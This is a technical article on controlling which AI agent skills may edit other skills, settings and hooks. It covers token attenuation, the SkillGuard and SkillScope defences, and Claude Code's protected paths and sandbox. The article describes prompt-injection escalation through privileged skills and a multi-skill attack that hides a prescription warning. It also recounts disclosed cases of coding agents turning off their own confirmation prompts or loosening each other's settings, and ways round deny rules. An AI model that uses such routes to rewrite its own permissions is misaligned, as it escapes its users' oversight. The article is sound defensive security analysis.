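The limit on editors would lead to a mixed arrangement, in which an agent could freely manage skills that run only in sessions with no more permissions than it has, while a person decides which of them to copy into the library used by sessions with more permissions. A could keep notes on researching competitors and use them the same afternoon, but could change B or C only by proposing the change. This is looser than the quarantine that Wu and colleagues proposed, since A can reuse its own notes without review. It gives A no new permissions, but a hostile instruction could still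 persist in those notes.

Human approval for the stronger skills looks worth the delay in a system with customer data or deployment credentials. Requiring approval is harder to justify for a hobbyist whose sessions all have the same permissions.

### OWASP's guidance

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, released version 0.5 of a list for skills in June 2026. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) recommends that every skill declare its permissions for files, the network, the shell and tools. It doesn't propose a separate permission for managing skills, but four of its ten entries contain advice on who may change them:

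| Risk | OWASP's severity rating | Relevant advice |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Over-privileged skills | High | Give extra review to skills that request write access to the agent's identity files |
| Weak isolation | High | Ask the user before a workspace skill overrides another skill |
| Update drift | Medium | Freeze skills in production, and have a person approve each update in a company |
| No governance | Medium | Require approval for every installation, and record who installed what |

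Most of this means sending changes through a person. OWASP presents update approval mainly as protection against bad releases from outside, such as one published from an author's hijacked account. It also mentions an attacker who edits a skill in a writable folder while the agent is running. Freezing skills would help against both, and against a less privileged skill inside the company, but it would also stop a self-evolving agent from revising its skills in production.

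OWASP's proposed file format, *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, is less helpful here. Its example denies a skill write access to three files that hold the agent's identity, memory and instructions, unless someone explicitly overrides this. The denial doesn't cover the folders where other skills are stored. The format does ask skill authors to list each file that a skill may write, so a harness that enforced the list would block most edits to other skills. But an author could list another skill's file without needing the override that the three files require.

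Installing one skill can change several other things. OWASP's *Skill Development Best Practices* recommends that an installer produce a plan before writing anything, listing the skills, hooks, settings and instruction files it will affect. The user can then decline, or later compare the plan with what the installer did. The plan would help a user notice, for example, that installing a document-formatting skill would also add a hook to every session.

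Approving a skill at installation doesn't settle who should control it later. OWASP describes a developer who leaves a company while a skill they installed keeps running with their credentials. A limit that compares a skill's permissions with its creator's only when the skill is created would miss this. The harness would have to check again when the creator's permissions change, or the company would have to transfer the skill to someone else.

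A later version of the list adds a risk that none of these designs handles by itself. *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP* (Ankerholz, 2026) reported in August that the fifth entry had become "Untrusted External Instructions", which covers skills that tell an agent to read a web page or remote file while it works. Whoever controls the page or file can change what the skill does without permission to edit it, and the reviewed file in the library stays the same. A company can prevent this by storing an approved copy of the page with the skill and treating any update to the copy as an edit to the skill.

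## Can a skill without management rights get another skill to use them?

It can if the skill that holds the rights acts on requests or text from the one that doesn't. Suppose the company with three skills adds a fourth, skill D, which reads notes about problems and edits the skills concerned. Only D has the right to edit skills. Skill A, which reads web pages and writes workspace files, can't change anything in the library itself. But if A can get D to rewrite skill B, A gains influence over the customer records.

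A could call D directly and ask for the change, or save a note in the workspace that D reads a week later. If both skills run in the same conversation, A doesn't need to do either. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu et al., 2026) points out that the model treats earlier skills' output as authoritative input when it runs later ones, and that this output can also affect which skill the model picks next. Text that A brings back from a web page might therefore lead the model to start D and make the change the text describes.

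### Why a check on the immediate caller misses it

When D edits B, an ordinary harness checks whether D has the right to edit skills. D has that right, so the edit goes through, and D has become a confused deputy. A stricter harness could also check the skill that called D, which would stop A from calling D directly. But A could call an intermediate skill that has management rights, and that skill could then call D and pass the check.

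Keeping a record of the whole chain only helps if the harness uses it to decide whether to allow a request. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes this problem in OAuth's rules for exchanging one token for another. The new token can list everyone who passed the request along, but the service that receives it considers only the current actor and leaves the earlier names for auditors.

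If A passes instructions to D through a saved note, no chain of calls links the two. D may start on a schedule days after A finished, and the harness will correctly record that the scheduler started it.

### Tokens that only get narrower

One solution for direct calls is *attenuation*, which means passing on a permission only in a narrower form. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token for cloud services whose permissions any holder can narrow but not widen. The token relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right signature, and the signature doesn't reveal the key.

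Their simplest example is a service that stores numbered chunks of data:

1. The service picks a random identifier $n$ and signs it with a key $K$ that only the service knows, which gives $s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, n)$. The token $(n, s_0)$ allows full access.
2. The holder wants to share only chunks 100 to 500. It writes this as a condition $c_1$ and uses the old signature as the key for a new one, $s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, c_1)$. It passes on $n$, $c_1$ and $s_1$, and keeps $s_0$ to itself.
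3. The next holder adds the condition $c_2$, "read only", in the same way, so that $s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$.
4. When someone presents the final token, the service recomputes the signatures from $K$, compares the last one, and checks the request against both conditions.

A recipient who deleted "read only" would have to supply $s_1$, which the previous holder never sent. A recipient can always add conditions, but a request must satisfy all of them, so an extra condition can't widen access.

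A condition can also require fresh proof from a third party, such as proof that the user is logged in to another service. A harness could therefore issue a skill-editing token that works only with a person's recent approval.

Macaroons are bearer tokens, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it within its conditions. Short expiry times and limits on where a token works reduce this risk. A more important weakness for skills is that if D receives a narrow token from A but also has a broad one of its own, the cryptography doesn't prevent D from using the broad one. The harness has to make D use the narrow token when it works for A.

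### A call chain in AlexClaw

AlexClaw, the small open-source agent with separate permissions for managing skills and workflows, uses signed tokens that it calls macaroon-style. According to AlexClaw's *Security Policy*, each step of a workflow gets a token containing the permissions that its skill declares. If that skill calls another, the harness narrows the token so that the called skill receives at most a subset of its caller's permissions. The harness also denies anything the called skill doesn't declare itself. For a chain of skills $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the last one can therefore use at most

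$$T_k = P(s_1) \cap P(s_2) \cap \dots \cap P(s_k)$$

where $P(s_i)$ is the set of permissions that skill $s_i$ declares.

In this invented example, a research skill calls an organiser, which calls a maintainer. The permission names come from AlexClaw's *Skill API Reference*. `web_read` lets a skill fetch web pages, `llm` lets it call a language model, and the two memory permissions let it search and store notes.

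| Skill | Permissions it declares | Allowed if the harness compares it only with its immediate caller | Allowed by the token |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Research | `web_read`, `llm`, `memory_read` | All three | All three |
| Organiser | `llm`, `memory_read`, `memory_write`, `skill_manage` | `llm`, `memory_read` | `llm`, `memory_read` |
| Maintainer | `llm`, `memory_read`, `skill_manage` | `llm`, `memory_read`, `skill_manage` | `llm`, `memory_read` |

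The third column shows how the check on the immediate caller fails. The organiser and the maintainer both declare `skill_manage`, so comparing their lists lets the edit through. But the token lost that permission at the first call and can't get it back. If a user starts the organiser directly, the maintainer can still edit skills.

The rule also blocks useful calls. Skills A and B share no permissions, so if A calls B to send a renewal reminder, B can't read the customer's record or send the email. An author might respond by declaring more permissions for A, which would give A the access the rule is meant to deny it. A strict intersection would also have stopped Hardy's compiler from saving its usage statistics.

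A better design lets a powerful skill offer a few narrow operations that run with its own permissions. For example, D could accept problem reports from any skill, as long as filing a report never changes the library.

AlexClaw's *Agent Authorization Layer* lists a denial for a token that lacks the permission, but not for a missing token. If some path through the software failed to attach a token, only the skill's declared list and the operator's rules would limit what the skill could do. Refusing requests without a token would be safer.

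### The depth limit and the core skills

AlexClaw also denies calls between skills beyond a depth of three by default, and the operator can change this limit. The limit prevents endless loops and restricts how far a mistake can spread. It does little against escalation, because A needs only one call to reach D. That protection comes from narrowing the token, which works at any depth.

AlexClaw lists no permission that covers calling another skill, so a skill apparently doesn't have to declare that it calls others. An operator can write a rule that stops particular skills from doing so.

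These checks apply only to *dynamic* skills, the ones a user adds. The *core* skills that come with AlexClaw skip all of them because AlexClaw trusts their code. A confused deputy is usually trusted code too, so this trust, though reasonable, doesn't rule out the problem. If a dynamic skill can call a core one, narrowing the token achieves nothing, because AlexClaw doesn't check the token when the core skill acts. AlexClaw's documentation doesn't make clear whether dynamic skills can call core ones.

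If they are, the size of the gap depends on each core skill's own safeguards. The shell skill, for example, is off by default, accepts only commands on a list, and in a workflow takes its command from the stored configuration instead of the previous step's output. Coder matters most for management rights, because it writes new skills from a plain-language description and can also create workflows. It seems to be a core skill. The skills it writes have to pass the same validation as uploaded ones, and the workflows it creates start out disabled, but a skill with no management rights could still use it to get new code written. AlexClaw could close the gap by applying the caller's token whenever a dynamic skill calls a core one.

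Outside agents, such as Claude Code, can also call AlexClaw's skills through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. These calls need a secret key and must satisfy the operator's rules, but AlexClaw doesn't run its depth or token checks on them. If an outside agent reads A's output and then calls a stronger skill, AlexClaw has no record that A was involved.

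A token's limits also don't carry over to the data a skill produces. Each step in a workflow gets a token based on its own skill's permissions, so a second step can act on the first step's output with permissions the first step lacked. AlexClaw filters the output of skills that fetch outside material, checking for 101 known injection phrases and some general signs of hidden or commanding text. It acknowledges that pattern matching can't catch new techniques. The filter makes attacks harder, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that the token provides for calls.

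### Why a declared tool list may restrict nothing

A skill's permission list in AlexClaw limits what the skill can request. The optional tool list in a SKILL.md file looks similar, but it usually loosens limits instead of setting them. Pandey and colleagues explain that at least one major agent removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool callable. If a skill lists only a file reader, the agent can read files without asking and can still write files under the session's ordinary rules.

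A longer list therefore gives a skill more freedom, and omitting the list doesn't restrict the skill. If A's list included the file editor, A could follow an instruction from a web page and change a file without the prompt that might have alerted the user. Every repository that installs the skill also gets the pre-approval.

Nothing stops a skill from using tools it hasn't listed, and authors tend to list too few. Among skills with a list, 88% of those on the marketplace ClawHub left out something their files could do, compared with 31% on SkillsMP. In older permission systems, such as Android's, developers tended to request too many permissions because an app couldn't use one it hadn't requested. The skill format also has no way to declare access to passwords or environment variables. Even a complete list gives little information about what a skill can do if the list includes the shell,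 because a script can use the shell to do almost anything the session can.

### Making the limits binding

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns the list into a rule that the harness enforces. Each skill gets a manifest of the permissions it needs. Before every tool call, SkillGuard translates the call into a type of action, such as posting to the web, and checks whether the session's policy allows it. For a shell command, a second, read-only agent works out what the command and its scripts would do, and SkillGuard blocks the command if that analysis fails.

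In the tests, two of the researchers wrote the manifests by hand from safe versions of the skills, then ran altered versions under them. This favours the defence, because a malicious publisher would write the manifest as well as the skill. But the tests automatically approved every declared permission, and a careful user might have refused some.

Another approach is to derive the limits from the user's request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as over-privileged if the request doesn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. For example, sending a report to a messaging service is fine if the user asks for that, but not if the user only wants to read the report.

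SkillScope first maps a skill's instructions and scripts as a graph of actions. A language model picks out suspicious actions and writes user requests that should trigger them. SkillScope then runs the skill twice for each request, with and without the suspicious action, and a model checks whether the task still succeeded. Finally, it rewrites SKILL.md and the scripts so that the action happens only when the request requires it.

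| | SkillGuard | SkillScope |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Source of the limits | A manifest for each skill | The user's task |
| Where they apply | In the harness, before each tool call | In the rewritten skill, which the model interprets |
| Test set | 50 skills, each with a subtle and an obvious malicious version, on three agents | 200 labelled skills, half of them over-privileged; rewriting tested on the 95 it detected |
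| Effect on unwanted actions | Successful subtle attacks fell from 35.3% to 20.7%, obvious ones from 36.7% to 18.0% | Over-privileged actions, counted once per task, fell from 472 to 54 |
| Effect on legitimate tasks | Completed tasks fell from 108 to 100 of 124 | All 249 still completed |

The two columns measure different things, so SkillScope's larger reduction doesn't show that it defends better against an attacker. Its starting figure of 472 also leaves out 35 cases it failed to detect. Its result on legitimate tasks is more convincing, because deleting the same actions left only 144 of the 249 tasks working.

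SkillGuard's results varied a lot between agents. With Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, 45 of 100 attacks still succeeded. With Claude Code, only five attacks succeeded even without protection, partly because the model often failed to finish complicated tasks of any kind. All eight lost tasks were on OpenAI's Codex, probably because some manifests left out a permission that a legitimate task needed.

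Many of the attacks that got past SkillGuard used only permissions the skill already had. One altered email skill forwarded the whole inbox to an outside address, which needed the same permissions as sending an ordinary message. Limiting who it could email would have helped. Finer permissions wouldn't have stopped a document skill that changed politically sensitive words in a file it was supposed to edit.

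SkillGuard's main weakness against indirect escalation is that it checks actions against one policy for the whole session. Loading a skill adds its permissions to that policy, so if A and D share a session, the agent can use D's permissions to follow an instruction that arrived through A, unless another rule denies the action. The session therefore has close to the union of the skills' permissions, whereas AlexClaw's tokens grant only their intersection. The 21 kinds of object SkillGuard protects also don't include a separate category for editing skills, so an edit would presumably count as writing a file.

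SkillScope has a different weakness because its guards are mostly sentences in SKILL.md, which the model sometimes missed among the surrounding instructions. Anyone who can edit the skill can remove them, and a self-evolving agent might delete one while tidying the file. Neither study tested whether a skill with fewer permissions could exploit one with more.

### Harm split across several skills

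Zhu and colleagues tested attacks in which no single skill looks harmful. In one example, a doctor uses three skills to review a patient's prescriptions. The first plays down drugs the patient recently stopped taking, the second lowers the severity of interactions with those drugs, and the third leaves low-priority alerts out of the summary. Each change has a plausible reason, but together they keep a severe warning out of the summary the doctor reads.

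The researchers used language models to build 213 such cases from skills on ClawHub, averaging just over three skills each. Three people checked every case. The attacker has to control at least two skills on the same agent, for example by publishing them as a bundle. Because the attacker already influences the skills' contents, the study doesn't test a skill that lacks any right to change others, though it does test the shared context through which such a skill would act.

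Across three agents and eight models, the attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average, ranging from 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% for Qwen 3 72B. The researchers kept only cases that had already worked once, so the rates measure how well successful attacks carry over to other systems, not how often a new attempt would work.

In cases with three skills, restoring any one of them to its original version cut the success rate to between 13% and 18%. A defence therefore doesn't have to find every altered skill, but scanners rarely found even one:

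| Defence | How often it missed the attack |
| :- | :- |
| Scanners that check one skill at a time | 86.6% to 94.3% of altered skills passed, compared with 91.3% to 96.8% of the originals |
| Scanners that check the skills together | 81.7% to 83.0% of altered sets passed, compared with 82.7% to 88.2% of the originals |
| DefenseClaw, which applies fixed and runtime policies | 90.6% of cases |
| ClawGuard, which checks each tool call against rules | 88.9% |
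| HITL Defense, which adds checks as the risk rises | 91.8% |
| AgentDoG, which examines the whole run | 82.5% |

Zhu and colleagues didn't test SkillGuard, SkillScope or tokens like AlexClaw's. All three would probably miss the prescription attack, because each skill only reads and writes the medical text it is supposed to handle. SkillScope looks for actions such as reading sensitive data or running commands, and leaving out an alert isn't one of them. All three defenses might do better on cases where the agent sends private data to an outside destination, if sending it requires a permission that a skill or task doesn't justify.

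The researchers also tried a scanner that summarises what each skill does, works out what the skills would do together and constructs a request that would lead to harm. With this scanner, the share of attacks that passed fell by more than 30 percentage points when each skill built on the previous one's output, but by less when the skills contributed separate pieces.

### What per-skill limits can guarantee in a shared context

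A limit on one skill works only if the harness can identify which skill caused an action. AlexClaw can do this for direct calls because each dynamic skill runs as a separate process with its own token. In Claude Code, the instructions of every loaded skill normally sit in one conversation, and the model has read all of them when it requests an edit. The harness can record which skills are loaded, but not which sentence led to the edit. Labelling one skill as "current" doesn't solve this, because text from A may influence the model while it is using D.

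For skills $s_1, \dots, s_n$ in one conversation, a harness that enforces their permission lists can therefore guarantee only that every action falls within

$$P(s_1) \cup P(s_2) \cup \dots \cup P(s_n)$$

The guarantee is still useful when no skill in the session has permission to edit skills, because none of them can then get an edit made there, whatever text the model reads. But once D is loaded, the guarantee no longer prevents A from getting an edit made through D's permission.

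A harness could instead keep only the permissions shared by every skill whose text has entered the conversation. That would prevent escalation within the session, but it would often leave the agent unable to work. After loading both A and B, the company's agent would have no permissions left.

Separate sessions are more practical. A could pass B a customer number, and the harness could check that it is a number before B's session starts. This stops A from passing on instructions, although A still chooses the customer. The check wouldn't help with the prescription review, where the skills have to exchange free text and the harm comes from what that text leaves out.

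To keep other skills from using D's management rights, the company should run D in a separate session. D will still have to read A's notes to learn what went wrong, so it should only propose edits for a person to accept or reject.

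## What stops an agent from rewriting its own settings and skill files?

Running skill D in its own session doesn't help if skill A's session can open B's SKILL.md in a file editor and change it. Something has to refuse that write. The model can decline to make it, or the harness, the operating system or the boundary of a separate machine can block it. Each of these lets different writes through:

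| Where the block sits | How it works | What still gets through |
| :- | :- | :- |
| An instruction to the model | The prompt tells the model to leave certain files alone | Any write the model makes after losing, misreading or setting aside the instruction |
| A rule in the harness | The harness checks each tool call before running it | Writes by a program the harness has already allowed to start, and writes to files nobody listed |
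| The operating system | It refuses the write, whichever program in the sandbox attempts it | Writes from outside the sandbox, and to any folder the sandbox leaves writable |
| A separate machine or service | The agent can't reach the user's own files | Whatever comes back, such as commits and shared folders |

The first row includes CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions for a Claude Code project. Anthropic explains that such text affects what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows.

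Instructions can still work well. In the EvoMal experiments, a specific warning almost completely stopped agents from copying harmful code. But instructions can be lost when a conversation gets long, because Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that this can drop a limit the user stated earlier, such as "don't push", and recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

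### Two disclosures from 2025

In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed that GitHub Copilot, in the code editor VS Code, could edit a project's settings file without the user's approval. One setting in that file turned off the confirmation prompts for Copilot's tools. A hostile instruction in something Copilot read could therefore lead it to turn off those prompts and then run commands on the developer's machine. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed the flaw that month. Rehberger reported a similar problem in Amp, another coding agent, and its makers fixed that too.

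In September, Rehberger described how two agents working on the same machine can loosen each other's restrictions. An agent that has to ask before changing its own settings may still be able to change the other agent's settings or instructions without asking, because it treats them as ordinary project files. The second agent loads the changed files the next time it starts and, with fewer restrictions, can loosen the first agent's settings in return. Each agent can then effectively do anything the other can.

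Protecting only an agent's own settings doesn't stop it from changing files that belong to other vendors' agents. Each vendor would have to protect those files as well, and keep up as the other vendors move or add them.

### How Claude Code came to protect skills

Claude Code keeps a project's settings in the `.claude` folder and its skills in `.claude/skills`. A *protected path* is a file or folder that the harness or operating system guards against writes by the agent. For part of 2026, Anthropic documented `.claude` as protected but exempted the folders for skills, commands and agent definitions, explaining that Claude routinely creates content there.

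*Claude Code Digest* (2026), a third-party summary of the documentation dated March 18, reports that `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips permission prompts, allowed automatic writes to skills. The mode kept its safeguards on folders such as `.git`, which holds a repository's history and settings. The digest recommends this as a way for agents to write and refine their own tools, but the same access would also let a hostile instruction be saved in a skill and persist after the session ends.

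The software didn't always match the documentation. In *--dangerously-skip-permissions isn't the ultimate solution*, an article from April 18, a user describes spending three hours trying to stop the prompts that appeared whenever Claude created, edited or deleted a skill. Allow rules, an approval hook and bypass mode all failed. The user suspected a bug introduced in version 2.1.79 and pointed to public reports of the same mismatch. For about a month, some users' skills probably had more protection than the documentation described.

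Anthropic then loosened bypass mode in two steps, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). On April 28, the mode stopped prompting for writes to skills, commands and agent definitions. On May 1, it also stopped prompting for writes to the rest of `.claude`, to `.git`, and to the other paths it still protected. After that, only catastrophic deletions triggered a prompt.

In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) made the other modes stricter by adding a prompt before Claude writes to files that can run code, such as the scripts a terminal runs when it opens and the settings of several build tools. The prompt appears even in the mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically.

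By late September the exemption for skills was gone. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed only one exception within `.claude`, for the separate working copies of a repository that Claude creates. By late November it listed several more, including plan files and Claude's memory notes. Skills weren't among them, although Anthropic presents these exceptions as examples, not a full list.

### What happens to a protected write now

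The result depends on the session's permission mode:

| Mode | What Claude can do without asking | What happens to a protected write |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Manual | Read files | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files in the working folder, and run common file commands | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan | Read and explore | A second model decides if auto mode is available; otherwise Claude Code asks |
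| Auto | Most things, with checks by a second model | The second model decides |
| Don't ask | Use tools the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | The write goes ahead |

Plan mode also lets the write go ahead in some sessions where the user has made bypass mode available.

Claude Code applies the table regardless of any allow rules in a settings file, even a rule that permits all edits in `.claude`. Otherwise, an agent could write itself such a rule and then edit the skills.

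A user's approval can cover more than it appears to. When Claude asks to change a file in the project's `.claude` folder, the prompt can offer to allow all edits in that folder until the session ends. A user who accepts this so Claude can fix a typo in `weekly-report` also lets it edit the project's settings and every other project skill. The user's personal `.claude` folder requires separate approval.

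Most users will now see fewer of these prompts because auto mode has become the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Unless someone has changed that setting, a model decides whether Claude may edit a skill.

### What the second model can and can't judge

In auto mode, this second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, receives the user's messages, the text of CLAUDE.md, and Claude's tool calls other than read-only lookups. Claude Code leaves out the results of tool calls, so text on a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly. This removes one common way to trick a checker into misusing its authority, known as the confused deputy problem.

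It also removes evidence. If Claude adds an upload step to `weekly-report` because a forum post recommended it, the classifier sees the edit and the user's request for a sales report, but not the post. It may well block an upload to an unknown website, because it looks for sensitive data being sent to outside destinations. A subtler change, such as a new rule for which spreadsheet rows to ignore, would be much harder to recognise as coming from someone other than the user.

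CLAUDE.md is also a weak point. Anthropic doesn't list the copy in a project's top folder as protected, and auto mode approves ordinary edits in the working folder without sending them to the classifier. Claude can apparently change a file that the classifier later reads as background. This wouldn't switch off the classifier, which still has its own rules, but the classifier shouldn't rely on text that Claude can edit freely.

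The classifier's default rules block several ways an agent could escape oversight without editing a settings file. Claude may not send keystrokes to its own terminal window to operate the menus, alter the stored record of a session, approve its own pull requests, or launch another agent without human approval or a sandbox. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

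Anthropic says auto mode doesn't guarantee safety, and it offers a stricter option. In a session started with `--restricted`, the classifier can't approve writes to protected paths, and bypass mode isn't available.

### Extensions that Claude writes for itself

Claude Code can also load *mods*, extensions whose code can respond to events in the harness. Claude can write mods, which it saves in a protected folder. Since November 9, the mods it writes turn on without a permission prompt in auto and bypass modes. On the same date, Anthropic also removed permission prompts for tool calls made by mods, even where the user has a rule requiring one. Deny rules and an organisation's policy still apply to those calls.

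An agent that can create a mod therefore has considerable management rights. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the write to the protected folder. This check is important because there is no separate prompt when the mod starts. Bypass mode has no such review.

A mod that a user installs can approve calls that a deny rule refuses. By default, it can't do this if the machine has managed settings, which an administrator controls, or if the session uses a company login. On a personal account without managed settings, the user can rely on a deny rule to protect the skills folder only if they trust every mod on the machine.

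### Why rules about commands miss some writes

Anthropic advises against relying on rules that deny shell commands as a way to protect skills, saying that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rule compares text, so it blocks the form of a command that Claude usually writes but misses the same program started in a different way.

The changelog lists several fixes for this problem. In April, Anthropic extended deny rules to commands that run inside certain other commands. In November, it applied the same path checks to the standard copy and move programs when a command calls them by their full path. Each fix covers more ways of writing a command, but there are unlimited ways to write one.

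Rules about files are better, because they check which file a tool is about to change. Claude Code applies them to its editing tools, to shell commands it recognises as changing files, and to files that receive a command's output. But they don't cover a script that opens a file itself. If somebody has added a line to `totals.py`, the script from the sales example, to make it rewrite SKILL.md, the rules won't stop the change, because the harness checks only the command that starts the script.

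File rules also have to account for *symbolic links*, which are files that point to other files. A link with a harmless name could lead to a skill file, so Claude Code checks both the path Claude requested and the file it leads to. A deny rule applies if either matches, while an allow rule applies only if both do. When a tool opens the file, it checks that the path still leads to the same place, in case something changed after the approval.

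Some developers keep their settings in a separate repository and link to them from the usual location. Protecting only the usual location would leave the real file unprotected, so Claude Code protects the linked file as well.

A deny rule can also miss nested skill folders. Claude Code can load skills from `.claude/skills` folders deeper inside a project, but a rule that simply names `.claude/skills` covers only the one in the folder where the session started. The rule has to match at any depth to cover them all.

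### Blocking the write in the operating system

Claude Code's optional sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses shell commands can reach. The limits also apply to any program a command starts, so they would stop the altered `totals.py` from writing anywhere the sandbox forbids, no matter how the script opens the file.

The sandbox combines its own settings with the user's permission rules, so a rule denying edits to the skills folders seems to be fairly strong protection for one person on one machine. The harness blocks edits from Claude's editing tools, and when the sandbox is on, the operating system also blocks edits from scripts. Deny rules apply even in bypass mode. However, the rule also stops Claude from maintaining any skills, including the recipe that its `/verify` skill records for starting an application.

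The arrangement has some gaps:

- By default, Claude can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox. An allow rule or bypass mode can approve the retry without a prompt. Users can turn retries off with the sandbox's strict mode.
- The sandbox covers shell commands. A separate tool server that can write files isn't a shell command, so it needs its own limits.
- Commands still need to write somewhere, and that place may be one where an agent looks for skills.

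Anthropic narrowed the last gap on November 6. With the sandbox on, Claude Code no longer loads skills from folders below the starting folder unless the user starts or moves a session there. Before that, a sandboxed command that could write to an ordinary subfolder might have created a skills folder inside it for Claude to load.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar protection in its sandbox. Commands can write to the workspace, except for the folders that hold Codex's settings and the repository's version-control data, which are read-only. Any write to those folders fails, so nobody has to interpret the text of a command or decide whether an edit looks reasonable.

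Codex's read-only folders are more reliable than Claude Code's protected paths, which depend on a prompt or a model in most modes, but they are less flexible. Codex has to leave the sandbox even for a routine task like saving a commit, because that requires writing to the version-control folder. The sandbox also protects only the folders on its list, so another agent's settings in the same workspace remain writable unless they are listed too.

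Unless the operating system provides some isolation, a harness rule works only on code that goes through the harness. AlexClaw's developers acknowledge that their agent's runtime can't confine a module written to escape it. Hermes Agent's external skill folders also need protection from the operating system, so a company that shares one among several agents should give the agents' accounts read-only access to it.

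### Ignoring what a file asks for

Claude Code also has a defence that doesn't depend on blocking the write. It refuses to accept certain settings from files that a project or an agent could easily change:

- If a project's settings file selects bypass mode, a terminal session starts in Manual mode instead. Cloud sessions ignore that choice from any settings file.
- A definition for a *subagent*, a helper that Claude starts for part of a task, can name a permission mode. Auto mode ignores it.
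- A setting that removes the last prompt for dangerous deletions works only if the user sets it before starting Claude Code.
- If an organisation sends its settings from Anthropic's servers, Claude Code keeps a copy on the machine. Since October 31, it has refused a copy that doesn't pass verification.

Verification is the strongest of these because an edited copy stops working. It suits settings that one administrator issues to everyone. It would also suit skills if a trusted person signed each version, as in the design Wu and colleagues proposed, but it would not suit skills that an agent revises several times a day.

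Project allow rules get a weaker version of this protection. Claude Code applies them only after the user trusts the project, and the trust prompt lists them. It then saves the user's answer for the whole repository, so a rule added later presumably takes effect without another prompt.

A user's personal settings file needs more care, because it can turn on bypass mode for every later session. Since October 30, users have been able to turn on a setting that blocks Claude's file tools from writing outside the working folders. The setting also blocks those tools from editing settings files in any mode, including bypass. It doesn't lock the project's skills or control what a script does, so it works best with the sandbox.

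Administrators can use managed settings to remove bypass and auto modes and to make their own permission rules the only ones that apply. With few exceptions, users and projects cannot override these settings.

### Using a separate machine

Anthropic recommends using bypass mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine without internet access. An agent there can rewrite every settings file in the environment without changing those on the user's computer. If the user deletes the environment after each task, this also deletes any changes to the agent's personal settings.

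Changes to a project's files usually outlast the container in which an agent made them. If the container shares the project's folder with the user's computer, an edited skill is already on that computer when the session ends. If the agent commits its work, everyone who downloads the commit also gets the edited skill. Hermes Agent deliberately copies changed skills back from some of its sandboxes. In each case, an edit that was harmless inside the container may take effect in a session with far more permissions.

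Docker advises users of its agent sandboxes to review the files an agent has changed before running them on their own machine. That review has to include files developers seldom look at, such as Git hooks, which are small programs Git can run whenever someone makes a commit. Hooks normally sit inside the `.git` folder, so they don't appear when a developer uses Git to view changes to the project. A developer could approve every visible change and still run an altered hook with the next commit.

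GitHub's agentic workflows avoid most of this by having a separate job make the writes. That job can refuse a change to a skill regardless of what happened on the agent's machine, as long as the skill's folder is on the job's list of protected folders.

### Which files belong on the list

A file needs protection if something with different permissions will later run or follow it. For this reason, Anthropic's list of protected locations includes any folder from which the user has loaded a mod. Claude Code runs the mod's code again whenever a file in that folder changes.

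| Kind of file | What a change could affect | Does Claude Code's list cover it? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Skills, saved commands and agent definitions | Later sessions, and colleagues who use the project | Yes, as part of `.claude` |
| The agent's settings, including its hooks | What the agent may do, and code that runs automatically | Yes |
| Standing instructions | Every session in the project | Not a CLAUDE.md in the project's top folder |
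| Lists of tool servers | Which outside programs the agent connects to | Yes |
| Terminal startup files | Every new terminal window | Yes, for the common shells |
| Git settings and hooks | Every commit | Yes, including the files of several tools that manage hooks |
| Editor settings | Tasks the editor runs, and sometimes another agent's permissions | Yes, for VS Code and the JetBrains editors |
| Build and package files | Code that runs when someone builds or installs the project | Settings for several tools, but not ordinary build scripts |
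| Automated jobs in the repository | Code that may run with the repository's credentials | Not by name |
| Scheduled jobs | Code that runs with nobody watching | Not by name |
| Other agents' settings and skills | Whatever those agents can do | Only if they sit in a listed folder |

A "no" in the last column doesn't always mean that Claude can change the file unnoticed. The operating system's scheduled jobs are usually outside the project, where accept-edits mode doesn't automatically approve edits. In auto mode, the classifier checks commits and pushes for changes that would send secrets elsewhere when an automated job runs.

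Claude Code's protected list also leaves out some other agents' settings, a gap that is harder to excuse. The list includes VS Code's folder, which happens to protect the settings that Copilot could change in the first 2025 disclosure. But it doesn't include Codex's settings folder, so in a project that uses both agents, Claude can edit that folder like any other part of the project. Users can add deny rules for it. Vendors could make this unnecessary by agreeing on a shared list, or on one parent folder that every agent protects.

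Skills belong in the same category as settings, even though they look like documents. Since May 29, Claude Code has automatically loaded plugins from the skills folder, and plugins can contain hooks. The folder can also hold mods, and since November 9, non-interactive sessions have reloaded these mods when their files change. An agent that can write to the skills folder may therefore be able to run code in the harness as well as change instructions.

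Ordinary build scripts are the hardest case because a programmer's agent has to edit them all the time. If each edit caused a prompt, the programmer would soon approve edits without looking. It makes more sense to let the agent edit these scripts without asking, but run builds in a sandbox without credentials and have someone review the changes before they reach a machine that has credentials.

The company with three skills has an easier task because skill A, which researches competitors, has no reason to change a build script, a settings file or a skill. The company can run A's session under an account that can write only to A's workspace. This works as long as no agent loads skills, settings or scripts from that workspace.

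## How should a new or changed skill be checked before it runs?

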